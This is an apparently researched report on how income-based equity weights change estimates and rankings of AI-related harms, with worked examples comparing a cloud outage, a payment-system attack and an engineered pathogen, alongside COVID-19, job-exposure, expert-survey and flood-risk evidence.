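No attacker has yet caused a pandemic with an engineered pathogen, so the closest evidence comes from COVID-19. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that there were 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without the pandemic. The population shares here are approximate:

| Countries | Share of world population | Share of excess deaths |
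|---|---|---|
| High-income | 16% | 15% |
| Upper-middle-income | 32% | 28% |
| Lower-middle-income | 43% | 53% |
| Low-income | 9% | 4% |

Lower-middle-income countries had more than their share of the deaths entirely because of India, which had about 4.7 million. Excluding India from the totals, lower-middle-income countries had about 31% of both the deaths and the people. India's government rejected the WHO figure. The low share for the poorest countries is also uncertain, because many of them do not register all deaths and the WHO filled the gaps with a statistical model.

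Age explains much of this pattern. COVID-19 killed mostly old people, and the poorest countries have relatively few of them. In 2022 Andrew Levin and colleagues found that infected people in developing countries were about twice as likely to die as people of the same age in rich countries. If a pathogen were equally dangerous at every age, poor countries would lose the protection of a young population and still have weaker hospitals. Vaccines might also reach them late again. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

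An engineered pandemic would probably kill a larger share of people in poor countries than in rich ones, but this forecast is based on a single pandemic. An attacker could also change the pattern by choosing where to release the pathogen. If it were released in a rich city and governments contained it within weeks, most of the deaths might occur there.

### Fraud and payment failures

The best-known fraud figures are dollar totals. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) cites an FBI figure of more than $2.77 billion in reported losses from business email fraud in 2024, and puts ransomware payments that year at about $814 million. Neither figure is broken down by victims' income, and the first covers only fraud reported to a US agency.

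Surveys of the public give a rough idea of losses to fraud relative to income. In 2024 the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a group that includes technology and security companies, reported that American victims lost the most in dollars, about $3,500 each on average. But it put total losses at more than 3% of national output in Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. The alliance scaled up online polls to whole populations, so its estimates may be far too high. If the ranking of countries is even roughly right, fraud takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, although the largest individual losses occur in rich ones.

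AI could make fraud more regressive by making it profitable to defraud poor people. Suppose a criminal spends $20 of working time on each target and one target in 50 pays. The criminal has to steal $1,000 from each victim to break even. If an AI system does the same work for 20 cents, stealing $10 is enough. Many people too poor to interest a human fraudster would then become targets, and past data would understate their share of future losses. This is conjecture, but it requires only that AI lower the cost per target, as email did for earlier fraud.

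A payment failure would affect different people from a fraud. Georgieva warns that a major attack on payments, trading or access to deposits could cause immediate losses and a broader loss of confidence. People who use only cash, many of them poor, would be safe at first. But some poor people rely on electronic payments. In Kenya, where most adults use mobile money, an outage could stop a street trader from buying stock the same morning. Whether a payment failure is regressive therefore depends on which system fails, and there is no good record of how losses from a long national outage vary by income.

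Georgieva also describes a severe scenario in which AI company shares fall and the losses spread through lenders and foreign investors. Shareholders would lose first, and they are mostly well off, so income weights would shrink that part of the loss. If the crash then caused a recession, many of those who lost their jobs would have owned no shares.

### Loss of work

The figures on jobs are forecasts of which tasks AI could affect, whether by helping workers or replacing them. The newest IMF figures, from October 2026, are that AI could affect 40% of jobs worldwide, 60% in advanced economies and 23% in low-income countries. allAfrica reports them in *Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs* (2026), but the headline wrongly gives the figure for advanced economies as the global one. The new figures differ little from those in the IMF's January 2024 study, which Georgieva's own article still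 cites for the global estimate. *The AI Pyramid* (Khatri and Khanal, 2026) cites the same study for a figure of 26% in low-income countries.

Slides from the IMF (2024) divide exposed jobs into those that AI is likely to complement and those it is less likely to complement. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* estimates a narrower measure, the share of jobs that generative AI could automate. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) summarises the results.

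| Measure | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| IMF: exposed, AI likely to help | 27% (advanced) | 16% (emerging) |
| IMF: exposed, AI less likely to help | 33% (advanced) | 24% (emerging) |
| World Bank: at risk of automation | 14.2% (high-income) | 4.5% (low- and middle-income) |
| World Bank: productivity could rise meaningfully | 18.7% (high-income) | 16.2% (low- and middle-income) |

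On both measures of risk, workers in richer countries are more exposed, but poorer countries have many more workers. High-income countries have about 600 million workers, and the rest of the world has about 2.9 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that they earn an average of $48,000 and $8,000 a year, respectively. If every job the World Bank considers at risk disappeared, about 85 million people in high-income countries and 130 million elsewhere would lose their work. High-income countries would bear 80% of the lost earnings. With $48,000 as the reference income and η = 1, the average weight on a dollar of lost earnings would be 2, and the poorer countries' share of the loss would rise from 20% to about 60%.

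The loss would still not be regressive. With the average earnings of all these workers as the reference, the average weight is only 0.6, because the richer workers lose a larger share of their combined income. Replacing the World Bank's rates with the IMF's 33% and 24% gives 0.9, so the direction is the same but the difference nearly disappears. (Both calculations use the simple income weight, which understates the harm of losing an entire income.)

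The pattern within countries may be similar. Khatri and Khanal cite evidence that generative AI most strongly affects highly educated, highly paid office workers. In developing countries, the workers whose jobs AI could automate often already have internet access, while those it could help often do not. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* reports that researchers call this "small buffer, big bottlenecks". Disruption could therefore reach poor countries before the gains do, and office staff who earn more than most of their neighbours might be the first to lose work.

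Measured job losses are much smaller than the exposure figures might suggest. Georgieva sees no apparent effect on overall employment so far, but IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand had fallen by about 10% in the most exposed occupations. According to allAfrica, Georgieva said that young people entering the labour market are particularly vulnerable because routine entry-level jobs are disappearing. They may have low incomes now but high expected earnings, so their equity weight depends on whether an analyst uses current or lifetime income.

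There are two reasons to expect a more regressive pattern later. First, Georgieva attributes poorer countries' low exposure to slow adoption rather than protection, so their exposure may rise as AI spreads. Second, AI could reduce tax revenue from workers. If governments then cut health care or food aid, people who never had an exposed job would also lose, though none of the exposure figures would include them.

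### What 272 experts expect

The broadest expert survey of AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked who is vulnerable but not how rich they are. Researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

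Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The top level, which starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, also covers intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments add no new safeguards:

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of the top level |
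|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition to develop AI quickly | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The averages are so close that their order means very little. The risk of inequality and unemployment was not in the top five, but the experts still gave it an 11% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Only five risks had a chance of at least 10% with those precautions in place.

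These estimates are the judgments of experts who agreed to answer a long survey about AI risk, and such people may worry about it more than other experts do. The researchers also note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do.

The experts rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" (including employees, consumers and members of the public) as the most vulnerable groups, usually 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Companies that provide computing power and data usually scored 2. The survey suggests that many of the losses would fall on people outside the AI industry, but its categories don't distinguish between people in rich and poor countries, so a bank customer in Norway and a garment worker in Bangladesh are grouped together.

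The ratings by industry are weak evidence of how vulnerability varies with income. The experts rated information, national security and finance as the most vulnerable sectors. Agriculture and manufacturing scored lower, which the researchers link to lower use of AI. Farming is the main source of work in many of the poorest countries, so people there may be less exposed. But the survey's definition of vulnerability includes how much a group interacts with AI or depends on it, and a farmer who loses a loan because a distant bank uses AI might not fit that definition well. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, so few were likely to know such a farmer's situation first-hand.

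Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, argue that debates about very advanced AI often treat its social impact as the same for every population. They hypothesise that AI systems that allocate credit, insurance and contracts will favour people with stable identities and traceable transactions. An informal trader without such records could be refused a loan and lose business and income as a result, even though no machine had taken over the work. The trader would then have even fewer records when next applying for a loan.

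The mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not measure how many people it has harmed. AI could also have the opposite effect. The World Bank report suggests that banks could use it to assess borrowers with no conventional credit history. Lechuga López and Lara add that exclusion would divide people within countries, because rich elites in poor countries would keep their access. If they are right, a single income weight for each country would miss much of the harm.

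Irwin, Wu and Barez argue in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) that AI safety researchers have concentrated on dangerous capabilities and neglected economic risks. They point out that a few rich countries have most of the advanced chips and leading AI companies, and can tax them. They propose that each government tax the use of AI within its own country, so that poorer countries would also receive revenue.

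Much of the inequality that Irwin and colleagues describe consists of gains that poor countries would miss. Catastrophe models normally leave these out, because someone whose income stays the same while others get richer has lost nothing relative to today, though they have lost something relative to a world where the gains were shared. An analyst who wants to include such losses has to specify the baseline, and that choice could easily matter more than the choice of η.

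### Losses that nobody records

Data on past losses probably make AI harms look more concentrated in rich countries than they are. A loss usually enters a database because someone filed an insurance claim, reported a crime or had to disclose a breach. Someone then has to put a price on it. People in poor countries are less likely to have insurance, and informal workers have no payslips to prove what they would have earned.

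Even relatively good databases have large gaps. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, only 4,667 events, or 3.53% of the total, have a loss figure above zero, which implies that more than 127,000 do not. The events with loss figures may not resemble the others, since a listed company with an insurer has more reason to calculate its loss than a family firm does. SaferAI's estimates of risk without AI draw on similar sources, including news reports, police data and figures from security companies.

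COVID-19 shows how large the gaps in official counts can be. Governments had reported about 5.4 million deaths from the disease by the end of 2021, little more than a third of the WHO's estimate of excess deaths. Statisticians could estimate the missing deaths because they knew roughly how many people die in a normal year, but they have no comparable baseline for stolen savings or days without power.

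Missing data distort a weighted total more than an unweighted one if the missing victims are poor. Suppose nobody recorded the $100 million that the poorest group lost in the payment attack:

| | All losses recorded | Poorest group missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted total | $1 billion | $900 million |
| Average weight | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Weighted total | $2.9 billion | $1.3 billion |

Omitting unrecorded losses lowers the unweighted total by 10% and the weighted total by 55%. Income weights can't correct this, because an unrecorded loss counts as zero whatever its weight. They can help correct for the low prices of what poor people lose. If a family's only phone is worth $40, a weight of 16 raises the loss to $640, provided the $40 was recorded.

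An analyst could scale up the recorded losses before weighting them. If a household survey found that people report one theft in four, the analyst would multiply reported thefts by four. Reporting rates differ by income, so each income group would need its own multiplier. Applying a large multiplier without such a survey could overstate losses, because some of the people missing from the data on stolen bank balances never had a bank account.

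## How the choice of weights changes the ranking of AI scenarios

Once an analyst has estimated what each income group would lose, including the losses nobody would record, it takes only a little arithmetic to see whether income weights change a ranking. Take a made-up example in which three groups of people earn an average of $60,000, $12,000 and $2,400 a year, and three AI scenarios are equally likely. A cloud outage mainly hurts businesses in rich countries. An attack on payment systems mainly hurts people in poorer countries who depend on electronic money. An engineered pathogen costs all three groups money in lost work and medical bills. Leaving deaths aside for now, the losses in billions of dollars are:

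| Scenario | $60,000 group | $12,000 group | $2,400 group | Unweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud outage | 80 | 4 | 0 | 84 |
| Payment attack | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Pathogen | 20 | 10 | 5 | 35 |

### Four rankings from one set of losses

With the richest group as the reference, each dollar the middle group loses has a weight of 5^η and each dollar the poorest group loses has a weight of 25^η. At η = 1 the weights are 5 and 25, and at η = 1.4 they are about 9.5 and 91. The weighted totals, again in billions of dollars, are:

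| η | Cloud outage | Payment attack | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 14 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 92 | 78 | 98 |
| 1 | 100 | 182 | 195 |
| 1.4 | 118 | 603 | 568 |
| 2 | 180 | 3,902 | 3,395 |

The cloud outage drops from first to last, trading places with the payment attack. The outage's total grows slowly because 95% of its losses fall on the richest group. At η = 1.4, the poorest group's $6 billion makes up 90% of the payment attack's weighted total, so the ranking depends heavily on a figure that is hard to estimate. If the poorest group lost $5.6 billion instead, the pathogen would stay in first place.

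To find where two scenarios change places, let x = 5^η, so that the weights are 1, x and x². The payment attack and the pathogen have equal weighted losses when

2 + 6x + 6x² = 20 + 10x + 5x²

This simplifies to x² − 4x − 18 = 0, and the only positive solution is x = 2 + √22 ≈ 6.69. Since x = 5^η, the switching value is η = ln 6.69 / ln 5 ≈ 1.18. The same method works for the other pairs:

| Pair | Equation | x | Switching value of η |
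|---|---|---|---|
| Outage and pathogen | 5x² + 6x − 60 = 0 | 2.92 | 0.66 |
| Outage and payment attack | 3x² + x − 39 = 0 | 3.44 | 0.77 |
| Payment attack and pathogen | x² − 4x − 18 = 0 | 6.69 | 1.18 |

Each pair of scenarios changes places only once, which gives four rankings. Below 0.66 the order is outage, pathogen, payment attack. Between 0.66 and 0.77 it is pathogen, outage, payment attack. Between 0.77 and 1.18 it is pathogen, payment attack, outage. Above 1.18 it is payment attack, pathogen, outage.

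Published values of η fall on both sides of 1.18. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 as plausible and uses 1.0. The pathogen ranks first at 1.0, and the payment attack ranks first at 1.3 and 1.5. At 1.25, the value Freeman and Groom recommend, the payment attack leads by only 2%.

The weighted losses from the payment attack and the pathogen are within about 7% of each other at both η = 1 and η = 1.4, so a government that protected against the wrong one first would lose little. Whether to use weights at all matters much more. Without weights, the outage is six times as bad as the payment attack, but at η = 1.4 the payment attack is five times as bad as the outage. Prest and colleagues give 1 to 2 as the typical range for η, and the outage ranks last throughout that range.

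### Adding 10,000 deaths

Suppose the pathogen also kills 10,000 people: 500 in the richest group, 2,000 in the middle group and 7,500 in the poorest. At a uniform VSL of $10 million, these deaths add $100 billion to the pathogen's total, raising it from $35 billion to $135 billion. The pathogen then ranks first without any income weights.

A VSL proportional to income gives a different ranking. If it is $10 million for the richest group, it is $2 million for the middle group and $400,000 for the poorest. The deaths in these groups then add $5 billion, $4 billion and $3 billion, or $12 billion in all. This brings the pathogen's total to only $47 billion, so the outage still ranks first.

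Income weights with η = 1 restore the missing value:

(5 × 1) + (4 × 5) + (3 × 25) = 100

The deaths count for $100 billion again because the weights rise exactly as fast as the VSL falls. With either method, the pathogen's total at η = 1 is $295 billion, compared with $182 billion for the payment attack.

Applying the weights to the uniform VSL as well would be a serious mistake. The deaths would count for $1,980 billion, and each death in the poorest group would count as much as 25 in the richest. *Social vulnerability in cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management* (Kind, Botzen and Aerts, 2020) therefore leaves out equity weights when it uses the same VSL for everyone.

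The two correct methods agree only at η = 1. With the uniform VSL, the value of the deaths stays at $100 billion at every η, while the payment attack's weighted losses grow with η and overtake the pathogen's at η ≈ 1.6. With the proportional VSL and income weights, the value of the deaths also grows with η, and the pathogen ranks above the payment attack at every η.

The level of the VSL can matter as much as the method. Without income weights, the pathogen's losses excluding deaths are $49 billion smaller than the outage's, so a uniform VSL ranks the pathogen first only if the VSL exceeds $4.9 million. That is about half the value the EPA uses for Americans but well above what most poor countries would use for themselves. The example also assumes that nobody dies in the outage. If hospitals lost their systems and 5,100 patients died, the outage's losses would equal the pathogen's even at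 $10 million per death.

### Concentrating the payment attack's losses

The weighted totals so far are calculated as if each victim lost only a small part of their income. The payment attack's $14 billion of losses would be spread over about 300 million people if each lost 1% of a year's income, but over only about 6 million if each lost half.

The unweighted total and the income weights are the same in both cases. But at η = 1, losing half of one's income does about 1.39 times as much harm per dollar as a small loss, so the payment attack's total rises from $182 billion to $252 billion. That exceeds the pathogen's total of $195 billion, which excludes deaths. The payment attack ranks higher if its victims each lose more than about 13% of their income, or about 65% if the pathogen's 10,000 deaths are included.

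Concentrating losses on fewer people also changes the switching values. If the payment attack's victims each lose half their income, and the losses in the other scenarios are small for each person, the payment attack comes first at any η above about 0.71 instead of 1.18. It then comes first whether η is 1 or 1.3, so finding out how many people would share the loss may be more useful than settling which of those values is right.

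The analyst has to make the same correction for every scenario. Some people could also lose half their income in a pathogen scenario, because they were too ill to work or lost their jobs. If all the pathogen's victims lost half their income, the same multiplier would apply to both scenarios and the pathogen would again rank higher at η = 1. Savings and refunds, which might differ between the scenarios, would also reduce the multiplier.

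### When the probabilities are uncertain

If the scenarios are not equally likely, the analyst multiplies each weighted loss by the scenario's probability. Without weights, the payment attack would have to be six times as likely as the outage to have the same expected loss. At η = 1, the outage would instead have to be 1.8 times as likely as the payment attack, and at η = 1.4 it would have to be 5.1 times as likely. A 7% difference in probability is enough to reverse the order of the payment attack and the pathogen at η = 1, and no forecaster can estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic that precisely.

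Suppose the analyst knows only that each scenario's yearly chance is between 0.1% and 1%. If every value in that range is equally plausible on a logarithmic scale, a chance between 0.1% and 0.2% is as plausible as one between 0.5% and 1%. The table gives the probability that the outage has a larger expected loss than the payment attack, again without deaths, when the two chances are independent:

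| Range for each scenario's yearly chance | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and equal | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tenfold, such as 0.1% to 1% | 98% | 27% | 4% |
| Hundredfold, such as 0.01% to 1% | 81% | 38% | 21% |
| Thousandfold, such as 0.001% to 1% | 73% | 42% | 29% |

With a tenfold range in the probabilities, the choice of weights still mostly determines the ranking. With a thousandfold range, the outage ranks higher 73% of the time without weights and 42% of the time at η = 1, so neither ranking deserves much confidence. In that case, better evidence about the probabilities would help more than agreement about η.

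The weights still matter to a decision. An analyst who has to choose now would use the average probability of each scenario, and here the averages are equal, so the best-guess ranking is the same as before and still depends on η. The uncertainty only makes that ranking more likely to be wrong.

In climate economics, the weights can matter more than the science. Errickson, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Equity more important in social cost of methane than climate uncertainty*, estimated the harm from one tonne of methane. With η = 1 but no weights between regions, their estimate was $658. With weights, and the United States as the reference, it was $8,290, nearly 13 times as much. Uncertainty about the climate gave a range of $4,560 to $12,900 around the weighted figure, so the top was less than three times the bottom. (Their range leaves out uncertainty about the economic model. Before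 weighting, switching from one such model to another raised the estimate by about 160%.)

AI scenarios are probably closer to the bottom rows of the table. Climate scientists can check their models against measurements going back to 1850, as Errickson and colleagues did, but no one can do that for a loss of control over AI. For common cyberattacks and fraud, where police and insurers have some data, the range may be narrow enough for the weights to matter more.

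### Weighted losses and a fixed $1 billion threshold

Changing the reference income doesn't change any of these rankings or the ratios between the totals. With the poorest group as the reference, the totals at η = 1 are 25 times smaller, at $4 billion for the outage, $7.3 billion for the payment attack and $7.8 billion for the pathogen. Similarly, Errickson and colleagues' estimate for a tonne of methane falls from $8,290 to $134 with sub-Saharan Africa as the reference, though the harm is identical.

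A fixed threshold makes the reference income matter. Suppose an AI-assisted attack destroys $0.2 billion of property belonging to the poorest group. At η = 1 the weighted loss depends on the reference group:

| Reference group | Weighted loss | More than $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $5 billion | Yes |
| $12,000 | $1 billion | No, exactly $1 billion |
| $2,400 | $0.2 billion | No |

An analyst could also make the opposite error and conclude that a very large loss falls below the threshold. If the richest group lost $10 billion of property and the analyst used the poorest group as the reference, the weighted loss would be $0.4 billion.

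California's and New York's AI laws set their property damage threshold at more than $1 billion in ordinary dollars, so the relevant comparison is with the unweighted loss. The attack on the poorest group causes too little damage to meet that threshold, but it would qualify if it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not count a fall in the value of equity as property damage. If much of the cloud outage's $80 billion loss to the richest group came from falling share prices, that part would not count. The law therefore gives zero weight to a kind of loss that falls mainly on well-off people, though that was probably not the reason for the exclusion.

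A legislature that wanted a weighted threshold would have to write both η and the reference income into the law. At η = 1.4, with the richest group as the reference, the same $0.2 billion would count as $18 billion, so developers would have good reason to lobby over η. A simpler rule would add a third threshold based on the number of people affected, such as 100,000 households that each lose more than a quarter of a year's income. This would protect poor victims without requiring anyone to agree on a weight.

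### Testing whether a ranking survives

An analyst can test a ranking of AI scenarios in five steps:

1. List each scenario's losses by income group in ordinary dollars, with deaths in a separate column.
2. Choose a range for η before calculating any totals, so that nobody can pick a range that suits the result. A range of 0 to 2 includes both the unweighted total and the values that Prest and colleagues call typical.
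3. Check whether either scenario in each pair is worse at every η.
4. For the remaining pairs, calculate the switching value and how far apart the two losses are on each side of it.
5. Repeat the exercise with other VSLs, other shares of income lost and probabilities drawn from the experts' ranges, and record how often each scenario comes first.

The third step only requires adding up the groups' losses, one group at a time, from poorest to richest. If one scenario has the larger running total at every stage, it is worse under any weights that rise as income falls, including capped weights. When deaths are left out, neither the payment attack nor the pathogen has the larger total at every stage. The payment attack costs the poorest group more ($6 billion against $5 billion), but the pathogen costs the two poorest groups more combined ($15 billion against $12 billion). When deaths are included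 and valued in proportion to income, the pathogen's running totals are $8 billion, $22 billion and $47 billion, and the payment attack's are $6 billion, $12 billion and $14 billion. The pathogen is then worse at every η, so the analyst doesn't have to defend a particular value.

Johnson and Geldner (2023), in *Alternative Risk Metrics to Evaluate Tradeoffs between Efficiency and Equity*, ran a similar test on flood protection in Louisiana. They compared ways to spend a $3.64 billion budget on raising houses above flood level or buying them out. They first chose the houses where each dollar spent would prevent the most dollar damage, then chose again as though every house cost the same to replace, and also tried 49 mixtures of these two rules.

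About half of the houses were on the list under all 51 rules. Johnson and Geldner suggest that a government could protect these first, since people who disagree about equity would still agree on them. They also found that, for a small move away from the pure dollar rule, giving up one percentage point of the reduction in dollar damage added about 4.2 points to the reduction in the measure that ignores house prices. An AI agency could use the same approach for precautions, starting with those that are on the list at every η in its range.

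### Priorities that weighting has reversed

Flood researchers have found real places that change rank. Frontuto, Dalmazzone and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Aversion, Inequality and Economic Evaluation of Flood Damages*, studied Durán, a city in Ecuador where much of the land floods about once every five years. They combined flood maps with a survey of household incomes and houses in 18 census sectors, eight of which flood that often. These are the expected yearly losses of the surveyed households in the four sectors with the most damage:

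| Sector | Average household income | Unweighted damage | Damage with income weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4002 | $7,153 | $13,901 (1st) | $57,056 (2nd) |
| 28008 | $5,943 | $12,723 (2nd) | $50,473 (3rd) |
| 6011 | $9,324 | $12,433 (3rd) | $31,884 (4th) |
| 18002 | $5,452 | $11,502 (4th) | $76,014 (1st) |

Sector 18002 rises from fourth to first because its households are poorer. Its lead grew when Frontuto and colleagues also adjusted for losses that are large relative to what a household owns, with an adjusted loss of $180,015 against $111,872 for sector 4002.

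The exact figures are uncertain because the survey covered only 10 to 13 households per sector, so one very poor family can dominate a total, and because the paper gives η as 1.5 in one place and 1.2 in another. The reversal seems more reliable. Multiplying each sector's damage by the average weight that Frontuto and colleagues report for it gives $20,531 for sector 18002 and $16,514 for sector 4002, so sector 18002 still has the larger weighted damage.

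Walsh and Hallegatte found a similar case on a larger scale in the Philippines, where Metro Manila loses more assets than Bicol but less well-being. *Socioeconomic distributional impacts of evaluating flood mitigation activities using equity-weighted benefit-cost analysis* found that buying out or retrofitting homes in New York City had higher benefit-cost ratios in richer neighbourhoods. Income weights changed that pattern and could shift investment towards poorer neighbourhoods. Higher values of η helped disadvantaged areas more but reduced the overall economic benefit.

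The methane estimates imply that weighting can reverse climate policy decisions too. Suppose a measure in the United States would cost $1,000 for each tonne of methane it prevents. That is more than the unweighted harm of $658 a tonne but far less than the weighted harm of $8,290. A measure in sub-Saharan Africa that costs $300 a tonne is worthwhile at the unweighted $658 but not at the weighted $134, which is lower because the people paying for the measure are poor. Under equity weighting, rich countries should therefore do more to cut methane and poor countries less.

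Weighting does not always change the order, even when it changes the totals enormously. Kind and colleagues compared three wards of Ho Chi Minh City in a flood that has a 1% chance of happening each year:

| Ward | Average income | Expected yearly damage | With weights, no aid or savings | With weights and targeted aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,700 | $109,000 | $2.9 million | $80,000 |
| 2 | $1,300 | $328,000 | $11.2 million | $342,000 |
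| 3 | $1,400 | $191,000 | $6.5 million | $157,000 |

If victims have no insurance, aid or savings, the losses are about 30 times as large as the ordinary damage, mostly because Kind and colleagues use the value of a statistical life for people whose losses exceed a year's income. If the government covers enough of the damage to keep victims from falling below the poverty line, or further below it, and victims spread the rest over five years, the losses are close to the ordinary damage. But Ward 2 ranks first, Ward 3 second and Ward 1 last in every case. Average incomes in the wards are similar, and Ward 2 has both the most damage and the lowest income, so weighting only strengthens the case for ranking it first.
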